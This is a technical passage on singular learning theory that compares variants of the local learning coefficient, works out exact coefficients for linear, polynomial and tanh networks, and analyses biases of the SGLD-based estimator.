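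Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a "behavioral loss", the mean squared difference between the outputs of two networks over the training inputs. They want to count the ways to change a network's weights without changing its function, and they give two reasons for replacing the training loss. First, researchers often study networks whose training has not reached a minimum. Second, even at a minimum, nearby weights can have the same average loss but compute a different function, unless the network is optimal. They note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence may suit language models better than squared error.

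In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume at a fixed threshold of this divergence rather than the volume's scaling exponent. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) that random initial weights land in the neighbourhood within 0.01 nats of the trained weights. They chose the divergence partly because it needs no labels, but concede that it loosens the connection to the training loss.

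The own-output coefficient uses no labels, so it does not measure how well the network fits the data. In the two-weight example, the pair at the origin is (½, 2) whether the target is x, −x or 100x. When the target is x, training would escape the saddle along a = b, while the loss rises along a = −b, but the coefficient treats both directions alike. It measures how precisely weights near the origin must be specified for this architecture to approximate the zero function. At an optimal parameter of a realizable truth, the network's own distribution is the truth, so D = K and the two coefficients agree, but elsewhere they measure different things.

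Moving ŵ also changes the distribution treated as the truth, so lower semicontinuity can fail. In the earlier model with mean a² + b² + c², the own-output coefficient is higher at the origin than at any other point, however close.

### Comparison at a local minimum

At a local minimum with excess loss, the original coefficient λ and the own-output coefficient both exist and can be compared. Bushnaq and colleagues claim that the own-output coefficient is always at least as large as λ, arguing that computing the same function is harder than achieving the same loss. That argument compares only the sets where the functions defining the two coefficients vanish, but each coefficient also depends on how fast its function grows away from that set.

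A network with one weight gives a counterexample. Let f(x) = w²x, with target −x. Then K = ½(w² + 1)², which has its minimum at w = 0, and K(w) − K(0) = w² + w⁴/2. The leading term near w = 0 is quadratic, so λ = ½. The network outputs zero at w = 0, so D = w⁴/2 and the own-output coefficient is ¼.

The difference comes from the error that the network makes at its minimum. Write f for the output at w, f* for the output at w*, and y for the label. In regression with unit noise,

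L(w) − L(w*) = E[(f − f*)(f* − y)] + D(w).

If w* reproduces the truth, f* − y is pure noise and the first term is zero. Otherwise this term can be as large as a constant times √D, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So every point with D < ε has L(w) − L(w*) below a constant times √ε. Comparing the volumes shows that the own-output coefficient is at least λ/2, and the example with w² attains this bound.

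Under relatively finite variance, the own-output coefficient is also at most λ, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues claim the reverse. Label noise alone makes the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio at least E[(f − f*)²], which equals 2D. The condition then implies that L(w) − L(w*) is at least a constant times D, so the loss difference is small only where D is small too. Hence, wherever the free energy formula applies, the own-output coefficient lies between λ/2 and λ, and using it in place of λ in that formula may understate the penalty by up to half.

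The claimed inequality can be strict when the condition fails. In Watanabe's example of a curve of means that almost follows a circle, λ = ¼, but D is close to a²/2, so the own-output coefficient is ½. Bushnaq and colleagues worried about this situation, in which different functions have almost the same loss.

### Coefficients at a finite scale

A network near a saddle is almost never exactly at it, and the own-output coefficient depends on the exact weights. The linear networks that Furman and Lau follow through training have five inputs and five outputs. If the hidden layers are at least five units wide and all weight matrices have full rank, a small change to the weights can change each of the 25 entries of the overall linear map independently, so the own-output coefficient is 25/2, or 12.5. Random initial weights have full rank with probability one, and gradient steps presumably preserve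 it. The exact coefficient should therefore stay at 12.5 throughout training, even when the network passes close to saddles of lower rank. If an estimate changes during training, it reflects the shape of D at some distance from the weights, not the limit in the definition.

Bushnaq and colleagues offer a quantity that suits this case. They drop the limit and define the coefficient at loss scale ε as

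λ(ε) = ε (d/dε) log V(ε),

the local slope of log V against log ε. Applied to the behavioral loss, twice this value is what they call the effective parameter count. Their illustration, the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c, has the same form as the earlier example of fragile degeneracy, and λ(ε) moves from ¼ at large scales to ½ at small ones. (They place the change at ε = c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴.)

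Even when the weights are exactly at the saddle, at the origin of the two-weight network, the formula converges slowly because multiplicity 2 introduces a logarithm. On the square where |a| and |b| are at most 1, the formula gives 0.35 at ε = 0.005 and 0.41 at ε = 0.00005, compared with the limit of 0.5.

Using a finite scale ε requires choosing its value, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the right choice an open problem. They suggest, for example, the size of the differences between networks trained from different random seeds. Using a finite scale also loses invariance under changes of coordinates.

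### Critical points inherited from a smaller network

Some critical points of a network come from narrower networks. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari described the construction in 2000, and *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) restates it and extends it to deep networks. The construction starts at a critical point of the narrower network and copies one hidden unit. Both copies keep the original unit's input weights, and they split its output weight v into μv and (1 − μ)v, where μ can be any real number. For every μ, the wider network computes the same function as the narrower one, and the gradient of its loss is also zero. One critical point of the narrower network therefore gives a line of critical points with equal loss in the wider one.

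Whether the points on the line are minima or saddles can depend on μ. In an example that can be worked out by hand, a hidden unit outputs e^(ux), the inputs 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, the target values are ½, 2 and ½, and the noise is normal with variance 1. A network with one unit, v e^(ux), has a local minimum at v = 1 and u = 0. It outputs 1 for every input there, so its errors are ½, −1 and ½, and the excess loss is ¼. A network with two units can fit the target exactly, for example with 1.25 · 7^x − 0.75 · 9^x.

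Now split the single unit, so that both input weights are 0 and the output weights are μ and 1 − μ. To test for a minimum, move the input weights apart, to (1 − μ)d and −μd. This choice keeps their weighted average at zero. To leading order the output changes by ½μ(1 − μ)d²x². Multiplying by the errors and averaging over the three inputs gives the change in loss,

L − L(w*) ≈ μ(1 − μ)d²/6.

Separating the two exponentials raises the loss when μ is between 0 and 1, so these points are local minima, and lowers it when μ is below 0 or above 1, so those points are saddles. The target has a peak in the middle, but two exponentials with positive output weights always add up to a convex curve, so separating them makes the fit worse. With one negative output weight, the sum can curve downward as the target does. If the target instead has a valley, with values 3/2, 0 and 3/2, the loss changes in the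 opposite direction, so the saddles lie between 0 and 1 and the minima outside.

*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) sorts such plateaus by whether they contain only local minima, only saddles, or both. It also proves that a network with one hidden layer has no local maxima, except at points around which the loss is constant. If the narrower network already reproduces the truth, every point of the plateau is a minimum, because no lower loss exists. If the narrower network is at a saddle, every point is a saddle, because the changes that lower its loss can also be made in the wider network.

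When a unit has several inputs, d becomes a vector, and the change in loss is μ(1 − μ) times a quadratic form in d. If this form takes both signs, every point of the line is a saddle, except possibly at μ = 0 and μ = 1. Each further input adds a direction in which the sign can differ. This fits the observation in *Geometry of Critical Sets and Existence of Saddle Branches* (2024) that embedding a local minimum in a wider network tends to produce saddles. That paper also describes branches of saddles that do not arise by embedding.

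*Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) considers three methods of embedding a network in a wider one. One method copies a unit, and another adds a unit with output weight zero. Adding such a unit leaves the function unchanged for any input weight, but the gradient need not be zero. In the example, if the new unit computes z^x, the derivative of the loss with respect to its output weight is (z − 1)²/6, which is zero only if z = 1, when the new unit is a copy of the old one.

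For the target with a peak, the original definition and the two repairs give these coefficients along the line:

| Part of the line | Type of point | Loss | Absolute value | Own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < μ < 1 | local minimum | 3/2 | 3/2 | 5/4 |
| μ < 0 or μ > 1 | saddle | undefined | 1 | 5/4 |
| μ = 0 or μ = 1 | degenerate saddle | undefined | 1 | 5/4 |

At the minima, the loss is quadratic in the total output weight, the average input weight and the separation d, and it is flat along the line. This gives λ = 3/2, whereas a regular model with four weights has λ = 2. Relatively finite variance holds there, so the local free energy grows like (3/2) log n on top of the linear term. The own-output divergence D is also quadratic in the first two directions, but the separation changes the output only at order d², so it enters D as d⁴ and contributes ¼. The total is 5/4, which is less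 than 3/2, so the claim of Bushnaq and colleagues also fails for this ordinary kind of embedded minimum.

All points on the line compute the same function with the same loss, but only some of them have a local learning coefficient. The own-output coefficient does not change at the boundary between the two kinds of point. The absolute-value coefficient drops there from 3/2 to 1, which would normally suggest a more degenerate point, but this is where the posterior starts to move away.

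Near the ends of the segment, the definition applies only in very small balls. The minimum with μ = 0.01 lies 0.014 from the end, measured in the output weights, and a ball with a larger radius contains points with lower loss. Within that radius, separating the two units raises the loss by less than about 10⁻⁶. The effect of separating them is therefore detectable only with a million samples or more, although the coefficient is 3/2 all the way to the end.

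A network can move along the segment at constant loss, leave it at an end, and then improve without ever increasing its loss. It can leave an isolated minimum only by first increasing its loss. *Geometry of Critical Sets and Existence of Saddle Branches* cites a result that networks wider than the number of samples have no "spurious valleys", regions from which every path to a global minimum must first increase the loss. The local coefficient gives no information about such exits, because they lie outside the ball that defines it.

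## Exact calculations of how the coefficient varies between optimal parameters

Two networks can compute the same optimal function with different weights and have different local learning coefficients. For most networks, nobody can calculate the difference exactly, because the only known exact method is resolution of singularities, which *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) calls intractable in general. A few families of networks are simple enough that their coefficients can be calculated exactly.

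### Two 2×2 matrices

Let a network compute W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are 2×2 matrices, and let the true map be zero. The network has eight weights, and the zero set is all pairs (W₁, W₂) with W₂W₁ = 0. If the inputs vary in both directions, K lies between two positive multiples of ‖W₂W₁‖², the sum of the squares of the product's four entries. We can therefore use that sum in place of K, by Lin's comparison rule.

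Suppose first that W₁ is invertible, so that W₂ = 0. W₁ stays invertible near this point, so we can use the four entries of W₂W₁ as coordinates in place of the entries of W₂. K is a sum of four squares in these coordinates, so λ = 4/2 = 2. The same holds if W₂ is invertible and W₁ = 0.

Now suppose that both matrices have rank one. After a change of basis in the input, hidden and output spaces, W₁ has a single 1 in its upper left corner and W₂ a single 1 in its lower right corner. Nearby, W₁ has rows (1 + a, b) and (c, d), and W₂ has rows (e, f) and (g, 1 + h). The entries of the product are

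p₁₁ = e(1 + a) + fc,

p₁₂ = eb + fd,

p₂₁ = g(1 + a) + (1 + h)c,

p₂₂ = gb + (1 + h)d.

To first order these are e, 0, g + c and d, so p₁₁, p₂₁ and p₂₂ can serve as three coordinates. If p₁₁ and p₂₁ are zero, W₂ sends the first column of W₁ to zero. That column is nonzero, so the rows of W₂ are parallel, and the first is a multiple of the second. If p₂₂ is also zero, then so is p₁₂. Therefore p₁₂ is a combination of the other three with smooth coefficients, so K is comparable to p₁₁² + p₂₁² + p₂₂² and λ = 3/2.

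The zero set is not smooth where W₂ = 0 and W₁ has rank one, because optima of the two previous kinds meet there. Row and column operations turn W₁ into a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and s, where s is near zero. If p and q are the columns of W₂ after these operations, K is comparable to |p|² + s²|q|². The first term contributes 1 to the coefficient. The second term is a product of s², which has coefficient 1/2, and |q|², which has coefficient 1, so it contributes the smaller value, 1/2. The total is again 3/2.

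If both matrices are zero, we can use polar coordinates in all eight weights. Since ‖W₂W₁‖² has degree 4, the radial factor of the zeta function is a multiple of 1/(4z + 8), with a pole at −2. The angular factor's poles come from the other zeros of ‖W₂W₁‖², and its largest pole is −3/2, so λ = 3/2 here too.

| Weights | λ | Rank of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| one matrix invertible, the other zero | 2 | 4 |
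| both of rank one | 3/2 | 3 |
| one of rank one, the other zero | 3/2 | 2 |
| both zero | 3/2 | 0 |

The global coefficient is the smallest of these values, 3/2. With a million samples, the difference of 1/2 between the coefficients at the optima amounts to 6.9 nats of local free energy.

The last column is relevant to a theorem in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026). The theorem states that the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum is at most 2λ, even if the minimum has excess loss. In suitable coordinates, the loss is a sum of squares, one for each unit of rank, plus a function of the remaining coordinates. Each square contributes 1/2 to λ, and the remaining function contributes at least 0. The bound is exact in the first two rows of the table and gives no information in the last row.

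### Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks

In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published the global coefficient for linear networks of any depth, and Lau and colleagues reproduce it in an appendix. Let the layers have widths H₀, …, H_M, let r be the rank of the true map, and let Δ_j = H_j − r. The formula uses only the narrowest layers. One has to find a set of ℓ + 1 layers, with s the sum of their Δ's, such that every Δ in the set is at most s/ℓ and every Δ outside it is larger than s/ℓ. Then

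λ = r(H₀ + H_M − r)/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)s²/(4ℓ) + ½ Σ Δ_iΔ_j,

where a is the remainder when s is divided by ℓ, and the last sum runs over all pairs of layers in the set. (Lau and colleagues leave a undefined.)

For the 2×2 network, all three layers belong to the set, so ℓ = 2, s = 6 and a = 0. The formula gives −36/8 + 12/2 = 3/2, which matches the table. When the true map is zero, the value can also be checked geometrically. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) prove in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that the threshold of ‖W_M···W₁‖² is half the codimension of the zero set. In the 2×2 case, the largest part of the zero set consists of pairs of rank-one matrices whose product is zero. It has dimension 5 in a space of dimension 8, so the codimension is 3 and the threshold is 3/2.

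Aoyagi's formula depends only on the layer widths and the rank of the true map, not on the ranks of the individual matrices, which distinguish the rows of the table. It therefore gives the minimum coefficient over all optima, but not the coefficient at a particular optimum or where the minimum occurs.

Lau and colleagues say as much. They add that they "don't expect" the local coefficients of linear networks to differ much between global minima, but do not know this for certain. Larger matrices show how far apart the values can be. For two n×n matrices and a true map of zero, the calculation for the 2×2 case carries over. If W₁ has rank k and W₂ has rank n − k, then

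λ = (n² − nk + k²)/2.

This is n²/2 for k = 0 or k = n, and 3n²/8 for k = n/2, so the largest value exceeds the smallest by a third. For n = 100, these values are 5,000 and 3,750. The gap widens with depth. With M square matrices, and n a multiple of M, Aoyagi's formula gives a smallest value of n²(M + 1)/(4M), which falls towards n²/4 as M grows. At an optimum where one matrix is zero and all the others are invertible, the coefficient is n²/2 at any depth. For n = 100 and M = 4, the smallest value is 3,125, and the coefficient at this optimum is 5,000.

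The coefficient is the same at every optimum if the true map has the highest rank r that the widths allow. Small changes to the weights at any optimum can then produce every nearby map of rank r, and the coefficient is r(H₀ + H_M − r)/2.

How much the gap matters for trained networks depends on which optima training reaches. For two square matrices and a true map of zero, the initial weights determine the final ranks of W₁ and W₂ under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the population loss. Gradient flow always converges to an optimum, because every critical point of this loss is optimal, and it leaves the matrix C = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ unchanged. At the optimum, W₂W₁ = 0, so the two terms of C act on perpendicular directions. The final rank of W₁ is therefore the number of positive eigenvalues of C, and the final rank of W₂ is the number of negative ones.

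For 2×2 matrices that start with independent standard normal entries, the two eigenvalues of C have the same sign with probability 1 − π/4. So about 21% of training runs end at an optimum with coefficient 2 and the other 79% at one with coefficient 3/2, although all of them learn the same function.

In wide networks the spread is relatively small. If both layers start at the same scale, about half of the eigenvalues of C are positive, and the number is rarely far from half for random matrices of this kind. The coefficient exceeds the minimum by (k − n/2)²/2. For n = 100 and k = 52, the excess is 2 and the minimum is 3,750, so the expectation of Lau and colleagues is accurate enough in practice. It fails if the first layer starts so much larger than the second that all eigenvalues of C are positive. Then W₂ shrinks to zero, W₁ stays invertible, and the coefficient is 5,000 for n = 100.

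The local coefficient can also be well above its minimum at optima that researchers construct at random. If the true map is the product of an invertible 100×100 matrix and a 100×100 matrix of rank 50, the local coefficient at those two matrices is 5,000, while Aoyagi's formula gives a minimum of 4,687.5. Lau and colleagues build some of their test networks from matrices of reduced rank, so an estimate above Aoyagi's value is not necessarily an error.

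### Polynomial networks

In all these examples of linear networks, the coefficients of different optima are within a factor of two of each other. With other activation functions, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* gives an example with one hidden unit, activation x^p and two weights, a and b, which computes ba^p x^p. When the target is the zero function, K is a multiple of b²a^(2p). Where b = 0 and a ≠ 0, K is quadratic in b, so λ = 1/2. Where a = 0, K grows like a^(2p), so λ = 1/(2p), which is also the global value. For p = 10, some optima therefore have ten times the coefficient of others. For any other target the network can compute, λ = 1/2.

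The note's main theorem gives conditions under which such differences cannot occur. These networks have a rescaling symmetry, so moving the weights in some directions never changes the function. Let d be the number of weights minus the number of these directions. A parameter is full if none of its units is inactive or redundant. The theorem concerns functions that only full parameters compute and that are not limits of functions from degenerate networks. At a full parameter, the differential of the map from weights to polynomials has rank at most d, and the parameter is good if the rank equals d.

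At a good parameter, suitable coordinates turn the map into a projection onto d of them. K is then comparable to a sum of d squares, so the local coefficient is d/2. If every real parameter that computes the function is good, the local coefficient is d/2 at all of them, except possibly at boundary points, where it may be higher. The global coefficient is also d/2 if at least one of these parameters lies in the interior.

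If the rank is r < d at a full parameter in the interior, the local coefficient there is at most (d + r)/4, because each of the d − r degenerate directions contributes at most 1/4 instead of 1/2. One such parameter makes the global coefficient less than d/2, even if most parameters for the same function are good.

The note proves that the coefficient is not always lower where the set of functions that the network can compute has a singularity. Two smooth branches of the set can cross at a function, and each of that function's parameters then lies over only one branch, where nothing distinguishes it from its neighbors. The function with a global coefficient of 4, mentioned earlier, is an example. It is a singular point of the set, but d = 8 and all its parameters are good. A cusp, in contrast, comes with a drop in rank at some parameter, and it lowers the coefficient if that parameter is real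 and lies in the interior.

Applying the theorem requires knowing every real parameter that computes the function. For some architectures, all full parameters are good, so no search is necessary. These include networks with an activation degree of at least 3 and one hidden layer that is no wider than the input and no narrower than the output. The theorem does not cover functions that a smaller network can compute, such as the zero function in the example, and spare units create the most degeneracy for those functions.

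### Networks with spare hidden units

When a model has spare units, Kurumadani's formula ½(r + (d − r)/s) applies at many smooth points of the zero set. At these points, Kurumadani treats the parameters that run along the zero set as constants. The remaining parameters must meet the formula's conditions, and d counts only those.

Take a network with one input, one output and four hidden units,

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) + a₃ tanh(b₃x) + a₄ tanh(b₄x),

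and let the true function be tanh(x). One unit is enough to compute it, so three are spare. At a typical optimum, the spare units have output weights of zero and input weights that differ from each other and from 0, 1 and −1. Five of the eight weights then change the output at first order, in five linearly independent ways, and λ = 5/2.

The network also computes tanh(x) when all four input weights are 1 and the output weights are positive and add up to 1. Three of the eight parameter directions run along the zero set, which leaves five. The output responds at first order to changes in the sum of the output weights and in the weighted average of the input weights. The other three directions move the input weights apart and change the output only at second order. With d = 5, r = 2 and s = 2, the formula gives λ = 7/4.

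Kurumadani's formula does not apply at singular points of the zero set, where the coefficient is often lowest. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives upper bounds at two such points. All weights of the spare units are zero at the first. At the second, the spare units' output weights are zero and their input weights equal those of a unit in the true network.

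The paper explains its bound as a shopping problem. The budget is the number of input weights of the spare units, and the number of items bought cannot exceed the number of those units' output weights. Each order of the Taylor expansion is a shelf, and each item on it costs that order. The shopper buys the cheapest items first and may buy fractions of an item. The bound on 2λ is the number of items bought plus the number of weights in the true network.

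In the example, the capacity is 3 and the true network has two weights. At the first point, the items have sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on, with one item of each size, because the expansion of tanh at zero has only odd powers. The item of size 1 fits, along with two thirds of the item of size 3, so 2λ ≤ 2 + 5/3 and λ ≤ 11/6. At the second point, the sizes are 2, 3, 4 and so on, because the true unit's own weights already account for the first-order term. The item of size 2 fits, along with a third of the item of size 3, so 2λ ≤ 2 + 4/3 and λ ≤ 5/3. Both bounds are exact here because the network has only one input.

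| Spare units | λ |
|---|---|
| output weights zero, input weights all different | 5/2 |
| copies of the true unit, with positive output weights | 7/4 |
| all weights zero | 11/6 |
| output weights zero, input weights copied from the true unit | 5/3 |

All four kinds of optimum compute tanh(x), and a regular model with eight parameters would have λ = 4. The global coefficient is 5/3.

The optimum with the lowest coefficient depends on the number of spare units. With up to eight of them in this architecture, copying the true unit's input weights gives a lower value than setting all spare weights to zero. With nine the two values tie, and from ten on the zero weights give the lower one. This happens because the terms that determine the coefficient have different degrees in the deviation of the spare input weights from each point. At the copied point the degrees start at 2 and rise by one with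 each term, whereas at zero they start at 1 and rise by two. Higher degrees lower the coefficient, and later terms matter more as spare units are added.

With more than one input, the bound can exceed the exact value. If the activation is linear, the two 2×2 matrices are a network of this type, and at the first point, the origin, the bound is 2 but the exact value is 3/2. For nonlinear polynomial activations, the paper covers only true networks without hidden units. It also requires an interior point, so the bound does not apply to optima of the second kind in mixture models, which lie on the boundary because mixing weights cannot be negative.

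### An algorithm for models with two parameters

No general procedure is practical for large models, but *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* presents an algorithm that always terminates for models with two parameters. It takes a polynomial with rational coefficients and returns the threshold at the origin.

The algorithm starts from the upper bound 1/δ on the threshold, where (δ, δ) is the point at which the diagonal enters the Newton polyhedron, here a polygon. To check whether the bound is exact, the algorithm takes the terms on each edge of the polygon separately and sets x = 1, which leaves a polynomial in y for each edge. If none of these polynomials has a root of multiplicity greater than δ, the threshold is exactly 1/δ. If one does, the algorithm uses that root to change coordinates and starts again.

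For K = (y − x²)² + x⁶, the diagonal enters at δ = 4/3, so the bound is 3/4. At x = 1, the edge terms (y − x²)² become (y − 1)², which has a double root. Since the multiplicity 2 is greater than 4/3, the algorithm replaces y by y + x². The new polynomial, y² + x⁶, passes the test with δ = 3/2. The threshold is therefore 2/3, which agrees with the sum rule's 1/2 + 1/6.

Earlier versions of this method could run forever, for example on K = ((1 − x)y − x)², whose zero set near the origin is the curve y = x + x² + x³ + …. Each change of coordinates removes one term of the series, so the bound falls from 1 to 3/4 to 2/3 and so on, but never reaches the true value of 1/2. The paper proves that if K has degree d_x in x and d_y in y, fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x changes are enough. If the test still fails after that, the threshold is one over the multiplicity of the root that makes it fail, which is 1/2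 in this example.

The paper applies the algorithm to polynomial networks that use the same 2×2 weight matrix in every layer. The entries of the matrix are θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁² (twice) and θ₂², and the true function is zero. With one layer, K is comparable to (θ₁ + θ₂)² + θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴, and the sum rule gives a coefficient of 3/4 at the origin. With two, three, four and five layers and the activation x², the algorithm gives 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. For activation x^p and L layers, every value the paper computes equals 3(p − 1)/(4(p^L − 1)), but the paper does not prove this pattern. All these networks have the same two parameters, so the coefficient decreases entirely because of the depth and the activation.

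For two parameters, the local coefficient is constant along each curve of optima, except at finitely many points where curves cross or have a cusp. K is a product of powers of distinct polynomials without repeated factors. At a smooth point of the zero set, only one of these polynomials vanishes, and if it occurs to the power k, the local coefficient is 1/k. In the example b²a^(2p), the coefficient is 1/2 along the curve b = 0 and 1/(2p) along the curve a = 0. To get the global coefficient, one runs the algorithm at each exceptional point and takes the smallest of the resulting values and the values along the curves. If an exceptional point has irrational coordinates, the algorithm does not yet apply.

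K need not be a polynomial, but the calculation requires a polynomial that is comparable to K near the optimum. Finding one is straightforward for polynomial networks but may take new methods for other activation functions. Computation time is also a limit. With activation x³ and five layers, the calculation did not finish within an hour. For larger networks, the paper suggests freezing all but two weights and calculating the coefficient for those two. This gives the exact coefficient of a two-dimensional slice of parameter space rather than of the whole network.

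## Estimating the local coefficient, and tests against known values

One can estimate λ(w*) without resolving singularities, by measuring the average rise in loss when random noise moves the weights away from w*. Lau and colleagues built such an estimator from a method Watanabe published in 2013 for the global coefficient.

### The estimator

Multiply the loss in the local free energy by an inverse temperature β > 0:

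F_n(β) = −log ∫_B exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The corresponding posterior is called tempered. A small β flattens it, so it spreads over weights with higher loss. Differentiating F_n(β) gives the average total loss under the tempered posterior:

F_n′(β) = E_β[nL_n(w)].

If we leave out the multiplicity, the free energy formula becomes F_n(β) ≈ nβL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log(nβ), whose derivative is nL_n(w*) + λ(w*)/β. Setting the two derivatives equal and solving for λ(w*) gives the estimator

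λ̂(w*) = nβ (E_β[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

With the usual choice, β = 1/log n, the average total loss is about nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n, which matches the ordinary free energy to leading order. A small β also reduces the effect of sampling noise. Typical weights in the tempered posterior have nK of about 1/β, so the random term √(nK) ξ_n in the total loss is of order 1/√β. Multiplying by β leaves an error of order √β in the estimate. By Watanabe's theorem, the error at β = 1/log n is U_n √(λ/(2 log n)) plus smaller terms, where U_n is a random variable with mean zero. With a million samples, the factor multiplying U_n is 6 for λ = 1,000 and 0.13 for λ = 1/2, so the relative error is much smaller for large coefficients.

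The definition of λ(w*) concerns weights whose loss is arbitrarily close to L(w*), but the estimator averages over weights whose loss is higher by about λ/(nβ). For the MNIST network with an estimated coefficient of about 1,000, this difference is 0.18 nats per image.

Multiplicity slows the estimator's convergence. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) derives the estimator's exact value without sampling noise for K = u²v² and a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 2. The coefficient is 1/2, but the estimator gives 0.43 at nβ = 10,000. By Cai's formula, it reaches 0.49 only when nβ is about 2 × 10⁴¹.

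### A Gaussian penalty instead of a ball

It is hard to confine a sampler to a small ball in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues therefore replace the ball with a quadratic penalty and sample from a density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where γ is the localization strength. In a direction where the loss is flat, this density is normal with standard deviation 1/√γ.

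If the loss is quadratic, we can work out the effect of the penalty exactly. Let x be the distance from w* along one direction, and let the loss rise by ½hx², so that h is the curvature. Then x is normal with variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the direction adds

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. For n = 100,000 and γ = 1, this gives:

| Curvature h | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
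| 0.001 | 0.448 |
| 0.0001 | 0.232 |
| 0.00001 | 0.040 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.00001 | −0.048 |
| −0.0001 | −3.3 |
| −0.00011 | −10.7 |

A steep direction contributes almost ½ to the estimate, and a flat one contributes nothing. The penalty makes the estimate too low for directions of intermediate steepness and for degenerate directions. A direction in which the loss rises like x⁴, for example, should contribute 1/4. With n = 100,000, it contributes 0.249 at γ = 1 but only about 0.18 at γ = 100.

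A direction of negative curvature makes a negative contribution, which grows without limit as nβ|h| approaches γ. Here, that limit is |h| = 0.000115. Beyond it, the density of the quadratic model has no finite integral. A real loss usually rises again further out, but the posterior is then concentrated far from w*, where the quadratic formula no longer describes the loss. A larger γ raises the limit, but any γ large enough to keep the integral finite for a curvature of −h also reduces the contribution of a direction with curvature +h to less than 1/4.

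A slope has a similar effect. If the loss changes like gx in an otherwise flat direction, the penalized posterior has its mean at x = −nβg/γ, which lowers the estimate by (nβg)²/γ. With n = 100,000 and γ = 1, a slope of 0.001 lowers the estimate by 75. In a steep direction, the posterior instead centers on the nearby minimum, where the loss is lower by g²/(2h), and the estimate falls by nβ times this amount. If training stops 0.001 nats above the minimum, the estimate is therefore too low by about 9 with 100,000 samples and about 72 with a million.

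Negative estimates are common early in training for this reason. Cai measured five MNIST networks after one epoch and found an average of −3,161. Lau and colleagues add that an estimate can be negative even at a true local minimum, if the sampler moves into a region of lower loss. They suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ, but warn that the first two may explore too little of the neighbourhood and that a large γ can outweigh the loss.

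### What is proved and what is conjectured

Hitchcock and Hoogland restate Watanabe's theorem for a bounded neighbourhood in which w* has the lowest loss and, among points with that loss, the lowest coefficient. Under the technical conditions of singular learning theory, the estimator is then asymptotically unbiased when β = β₀/log n for any fixed β₀ > 0. The theorem does not cover the Gaussian penalty, which never fully excludes any weights.

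For the penalized problem, Lau and colleagues state that the free energy and the average total loss at β = 1/log n have the same two leading terms, nL_n(w*) and λ̃(w*) log n. They conjecture that λ̃(w*) equals λ(w*) under certain conditions on γ, but leave the conditions and the proof to future work.

A fixed γ is not enough in general. The penalty makes distant weights less likely by a factor that does not change with n, so as n grows, the posterior moves to wherever the loss is lowest. If w* is optimal, λ̃(w*) is the smallest coefficient among all optimal parameters, which is the global coefficient. If w* has excess loss δ, the posterior moves away from w* and the estimate falls towards −nβδ.

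Letting γ grow with n does not fix the estimate at a minimum with excess loss. To outweigh a gain of nβδ at a fixed distance, γ has to grow in proportion to nβ, but then even a steep direction never contributes its full ½ to the estimate. In the earlier one-parameter example, K = 8/15 + w⁴/2 − 3w⁵/5 + w⁶/6 has a local minimum at 0 and its global minimum at 2. With n = 100,000, the penalized loss is lowest at 0 only if γ is above about 2,400. The estimate at 0 is then about 0.002, but the true coefficient is 1/4.

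In practice one would use a small γ and start the sampler at 0. To reach the global minimum, it has to cross a barrier at w = 1, where nβ times the rise in loss is 579. It will practically never cross it, so the average loss along its path gives an estimate close to 1/4. The estimate is therefore right only because the sampler fails to reach its target distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider this an open problem, and say that explaining why these samplers work requires knowing what determines the region they explore.

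### Sampling by noisy gradient steps

Lau and colleagues sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. Starting at w*, each step changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2) [−nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √ε η,

where ε is the step size, L_m is the loss on a minibatch of m examples, and η is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The gradient term pulls the weights towards lower loss, the penalty term pulls them back to w*, and the noise spreads them out. After a burn-in period, one averages the minibatch losses along the path and subtracts the loss at w*. The cost is roughly that of ordinary training steps.

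Furman and Lau note that minibatches remove the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. The existing convergence proofs do not help with degenerate networks either. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that these proofs typically limit how fast the gradient may grow, usually to linear growth. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly whenever N > 1. Earlier work shows that with such a gradient the same algorithm diverges even on the full data.

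The quadratic case also shows how the step size affects the estimate. If the penalty is weak and the steps are small, a direction with curvature h contributes about

½ (1 − exp(−εnβhT))

after T steps from w*. Directions with little curvature therefore count too little if εT is small. For large T the contribution tends to ½/(1 − εnβh/4), so steep directions count too much, and the sampler becomes unstable when εnβh reaches 4. One run can make both errors in different directions, and they can cancel in the total.

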